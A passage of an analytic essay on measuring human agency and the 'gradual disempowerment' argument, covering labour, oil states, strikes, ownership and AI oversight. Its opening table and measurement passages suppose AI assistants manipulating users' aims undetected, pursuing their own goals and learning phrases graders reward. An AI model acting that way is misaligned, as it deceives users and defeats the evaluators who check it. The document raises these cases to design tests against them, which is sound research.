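| Empowerment | A model of how actions change the world | Whether anyone wants the outcomes | Add options nobody wants |
| Goal-attainment power | A list of goals and a model of how people pursue them | Where the goals came from | Fill the list with easy variants of one goal |
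| Goal revelation | A record of what people wanted and what happened | Whether people got what they wanted | Give each goal its own distinctive wrong result |
| Distortion ratings | Transcripts and a reliable classifier | What users value and do afterwards | Influence users so smoothly that they never object |
| Assistant benchmarks | Simulated users and a grader | Effects on real people | Learn the phrases that graders reward |

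The two analysts' firm would want to know whether a different aim would have led to a different result, and goal-attainment power comes closest to measuring this. It is also the hardest measure to calculate for real people, because it depends on what they would do to pursue goals they don't have.

Researchers could measure this directly by giving each participant a random goal from a fixed list, such as contesting a parking fine or finding a cheaper pension, and recording how often people succeed with and without an assistant. Squaring the success rate for each goal and adding up the squares would give the sum in the formula. An assistant that pursued a goal of its own would do badly, because each participant's goal is assigned at random. Repeating the test without the assistant after several months of use would show how much of people's power depended on it.

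Studies that assign goals to participants can't show whether an assistant changes what people want. To test this, researchers could ask people to write down their aims before consulting an AI, and again some weeks after acting on its advice. A change in aims wouldn't prove manipulation, because good advice changes minds too. But if researchers randomly assigned people to assistants with different leanings, and their aims came to differ in line with those leanings, the assistants would have caused the difference, even if every participant felt the choice was their own.

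## Does human power in society depend on doing the work?

Tests of individual agency can miss a loss that affects many people at once. Suppose a thousand managers each replace a junior employee with AI. Every manager chooses freely, checks the output and could reverse the decision. But the juniors lose the work that gave them bargaining power, though nobody decided that people like them should have less influence. Their professions may also lose their next generation of experts. Such losses are the most serious objection to treating the share of work people do as a side issue. If people have power partly because others need their work, that share could be a cause of agency even though it is a poor measure of agency.

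### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out this argument in 2025 and called the process "gradual disempowerment". They argue that companies pay wages because they need workers, and that governments look after citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In their scenario, AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one job after another. A company that keeps people in those jobs loses business to rivals that don't, so it may switch to AI even if its managers would prefer that nobody did. Countries face similar pressure from other countries.

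As people earn a smaller share of the economy's income, they have less money to spend and less bargaining power. AI also starts to produce much of what they read and watch, and to do much of the work of government. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because people with little economic power struggle to win laws that protect them. This can happen without any AI seeking power or any user feeling that they have lost control.

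In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti describes what people would lose as a kind of veto. Rulers depend on other people to run the factories and fight the wars, and those people can refuse.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government funded by oil gets little of its revenue from educated workers, so it has less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect a government funded by taxes from AI companies to behave the same way. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

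The comparison depends on disputed research about oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large literature that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that relying more on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep far more of the profits. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, also complains that governments conceal the most useful figures and that researchers have learned almost all they can from the usual country-by-country datasets.

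Oil states also differ greatly from one another. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and were both ruled by long-standing autocrats.

| Country | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

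*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to claim that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because revolt was a credible threat. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt much less threatening.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with an effective civil service before it found oil, and Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that countries that were already fairly democratic generally avoided political damage from oil discoveries. This is encouraging for democracies now adopting AI, but Norway's oil never replaced its workforce. The government still relies on Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and pay income tax, so we can't infer from Norway what happens to a democracy that no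 longer needs most of its citizens' work.

### When work has given people power

Doing the work has often brought no power. Enslaved people, for example, grew most of the cotton in the American South. A reader commenting on *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* raises this objection to the idea of a centuries-old bargain in which workers exchange labour for income and a stake in the economy. The reader cites slavery, indentured labour and the violent suppression of unions well into the twentieth century.

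Enslaved people could rarely refuse to work without risking torture or death. During the American Civil War, many could escape to the Union army. The historian W. E. B. Du Bois called this a "general strike" and estimated that it involved perhaps half a million people. They deprived the Confederacy of labour, and many went on to work or fight for the Union. The South had depended on their labour just as much before the war, but now they could take it elsewhere.

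Belgian workers used a strike to win the vote. In April 1893, after parliament rejected universal male suffrage, the Belgian Labour Party called a general strike. Within days parliament gave all adult men a vote, with extra votes for some, including those with property or more education. In 1902 workers struck again, this time for equal votes, but the strike failed.

Scarce skills don't guarantee that a strike will succeed either. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government fired more than 11,000 of them. It kept a reduced service going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike. The controllers' skills took years to acquire, but the strike was illegal, and the government could manage without them for long enough.

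Needing people's work can even make coercing them more tempting. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, wages rose in much of western Europe because workers were scarce. In much of eastern Europe, landlords instead tightened serfdom over the following centuries.

A group's power therefore depends more on what it can stop than on how much of the work it does. Suppose ten clerks do 5% of the administrative work at a hospital and AI does the rest, but no payment can go out without a clerk's approval. If the clerks walk out, all payments stop. A hundred porters who do all the carrying may have much less leverage if an agency can replace them the same day.

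Economists disagree about how far pressure from workers explains the spread of the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended it to head off revolution, because the vote was harder to take back than a promise of higher wages or benefits. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that some elites wanted a wider electorate for their own reasons. In nineteenth-century Britain, for example, a wider electorate encouraged politicians to spend more on public goods such as sanitation and less on favours for a few. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, a population that can't threaten elites has less chance of winning new rights. Lizzeri and Persico's account makes reform without such a threat more plausible.

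The evidence on taxation is also mixed. In a 2004 study of 113 countries, Ross found no general tendency for higher taxes to bring democracy, but he did find some evidence that countries became more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received. People seem to demand more say when they feel they are getting a bad deal. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in their history of taxes on the rich, trace the steepest increases to the mass armies of the two world wars. Once governments were conscripting ordinary men, it was easier to argue that the rich should sacrifice something too, and that argument would be weaker if machines did the fighting.

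### Votes, law and ownership

People can also have power without doing any work that others need. In democracies, for example, governments keep paying pensioners long after they have left their jobs, partly because pensioners vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that law will become a key means of keeping people involved in important decisions when competition favours replacing them.

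Taxes and benefits reduce income inequality considerably in most rich democracies, so *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes too far in claiming that democratic oversight has done nothing to reverse the inequality that private power creates. The paper uses this claim to argue that it is "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain the power of AI and the companies behind it. But governments in these democracies still need most people to work, so this evidence, like Norway's, doesn't show what would happen if they didn't.

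Formal power can also outlast real power. British ministers still govern in the king's name, and his signature turns bills into law, but he doesn't decide what they contain. Elected politicians could likewise keep signing laws drafted by AI systems, on the advice of other AI systems. The comparison has a weakness, because British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown.

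Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. People who expect to lose power may fight long before they lose it, which is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But the opposition might still fail, and strikes, one of its oldest methods, work only while someone needs the strikers' labour.

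Ownership is the other main alternative to labour as a source of power. Shareholders can replace a company's directors without doing any of its work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI ended wages, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned and give it to people. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power, despite AI systems being technically aligned, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

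This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but people with no shares and no wage would be powerless under either outcome. Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Both points depend on whom the AI is aligned to, and on whether the people who lose influence first keep enough of it to get a response.

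Owners can lose their position too. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humanity to the feudal aristocracy at the time of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats began with a great deal of property, but that didn't keep them dominant in the new economy. Property is also only as secure as the government that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, unlike people who live entirely on investments.

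Ordinary savers may not be able to invest in the most profitable companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell writes that investment returns are moving into private companies. For example, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. Trammell thinks that under full automation, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous.

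Less work could also give people more political power. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that Athenian democracy worked, as far as it did, because citizens had time for it, and that AI could give people that time again. Athens is an awkward precedent because citizens had that time partly because enslaved people did much of the work. It shows that a group can govern while others do its work, but Athenian citizens also rowed the city's warships and fought in its army, so the city needed them for more than their votes.

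### Will people move into controlling AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that human work will become unnecessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have always used technology to increase their power. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do.

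Narayanan and Kapoor compare this shift to the one in factories, where people once did most of the work by hand and now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns. People could control AI through audits, limits on what a system can access, automatic shutdowns and reversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every action, because that would slow the AI so much that the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They think companies will mostly pay for control voluntarily, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, but they also want regulation to reinforce it.

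The New Republic quotes an experienced engineer who already feels more like an "AI manager" because he prompts one AI agent to write code and another to test it, then reviews the result.

A critic in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that when machines replaced muscles, people moved on to work with their brains, and it isn't clear what they would move on to when machines do that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that somebody still has to decide what the machines are for and whether they are doing it. That is plausible, but one person can already direct several agents, so it's unclear how many people this work would employ.

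Whether supervising AI would give people leverage depends on what happens when they stop. Supervisors have a strong position if the AI system starts making expensive mistakes within an hour, but not if it can run safely for six months without them. The commercial reason to employ supervisors is that AI makes mistakes, so their leverage would shrink as AI became more reliable, unless the law required a person for some other reason. Society might want people in charge because its members disagree about what the machines should do, but a company has little reason to pay for that.

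### Technology that makes expertise more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI's effect on workers depends on the kind of AI that companies build. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Expertise pays well when it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people safe, but in the United States the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

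The three economists distinguish five types of technology.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automates a task | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
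| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Lets less expert people do expert tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

They think only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions so simple that an untrained person can follow them, which would make the mechanics' training worthless. The second helps trained mechanics with difficult diagnoses, though it might also let novices compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few workers to displace.

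Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Both technologies save labour, but AI also threatens to make writers' storytelling expertise much less valuable, which word processors don't do.

The hope for new tasks has some historical support. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But for most of that period, no machine could learn a new job as easily as a person could. If AI can do new tasks as soon as they appear, creating them will help workers less. Acemoglu and colleagues think that in many jobs AI will be better at working with experts than at replacing them, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless and an assistant doesn't. This argument also gets weaker as AI gets more reliable. They also think companies underinvest in pro-worker AI, and propose changes to taxes,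 competition policy and the protection of workers' expertise.

In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell from Acemoglu and colleagues' paper what pro-worker AI is. The spacecraft example shows part of the difficulty, since they admit that a later version of the same tool could bring in new competitors for the mechanics it had trained. Whether a tool counts as pro-worker can therefore depend on which workers one considers and when.

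The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025: A matter of choice* also rejects the idea that technology determines the outcome. It builds on Sen's capability approach and asks what choices would make AI widen people's opportunities. The report recommends an economy in which people and AI complement each other, innovation aimed at human needs, and investment in education and health. In its international survey, about half of respondents thought AI could automate their jobs, and six in ten expected it to help their employment. The report describes the choices better than it explains why companies and governments under competitive pressure would make them.

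### Measuring power across a society

Labour's share of income is the easiest of the social measures to obtain, because national statistics already include it. It equals the total paid to workers divided by all the income in the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. After automation it produces 200 and pays them 90:

Before: 60 / 100 = 60%

After: 90 / 200 = 45%

Workers are 50% better off, but others have gained much more, so workers receive a smaller share of total income. That smaller share may matter more for their power than the 50% gain, though the gain matters more for their living standards. Labour's share of income is a flawed measure of workers' power because it counts an executive's salary as labour income, just like a cleaner's. It also doesn't show whether workers could stop anything important by leaving. Governments could assess this by asking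 employers in essential services every few years how long they could operate without their staff.

Figures on ownership would show whether income from capital is replacing wages for most people or only for a few. One useful measure is the share of households that could live on their investments if their wages stopped. Researchers should measure control separately from ownership, because people who save through an index fund own a small part of many companies, but the fund's managers usually cast the shareholder votes.

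The ability to contest decisions is the closest of these measures to agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human agency across a civilisation as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By this definition, AI could do nearly all the work without disempowering people, as long as people could still change what it does.

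A right of appeal is not enough to show this. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used a simple automated calculation, not modern AI, to accuse welfare recipients of being overpaid. The calculation spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which gave false results for anyone with irregular work. People could appeal, but they often had to find years-old payslips to do so. Some won their cases in 2017, but the government kept demanding money from others in the same position. It did not concede that such debts were unlawful until late 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

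The number of appeals would have been a poor guide to what was going wrong, because people who don't appeal may be satisfied or may not know that a machine made the decision. A regulator could have volunteers appeal against decisions it knows are wrong. It could then measure how many the agency reverses, how long that takes, and whether the agency corrects the same error in other people's cases. The regulator could also require the agency to run without the system for a week each year. An agency that can't do this has lost much of its power to refuse the system's next update, even if its contract allows it to.
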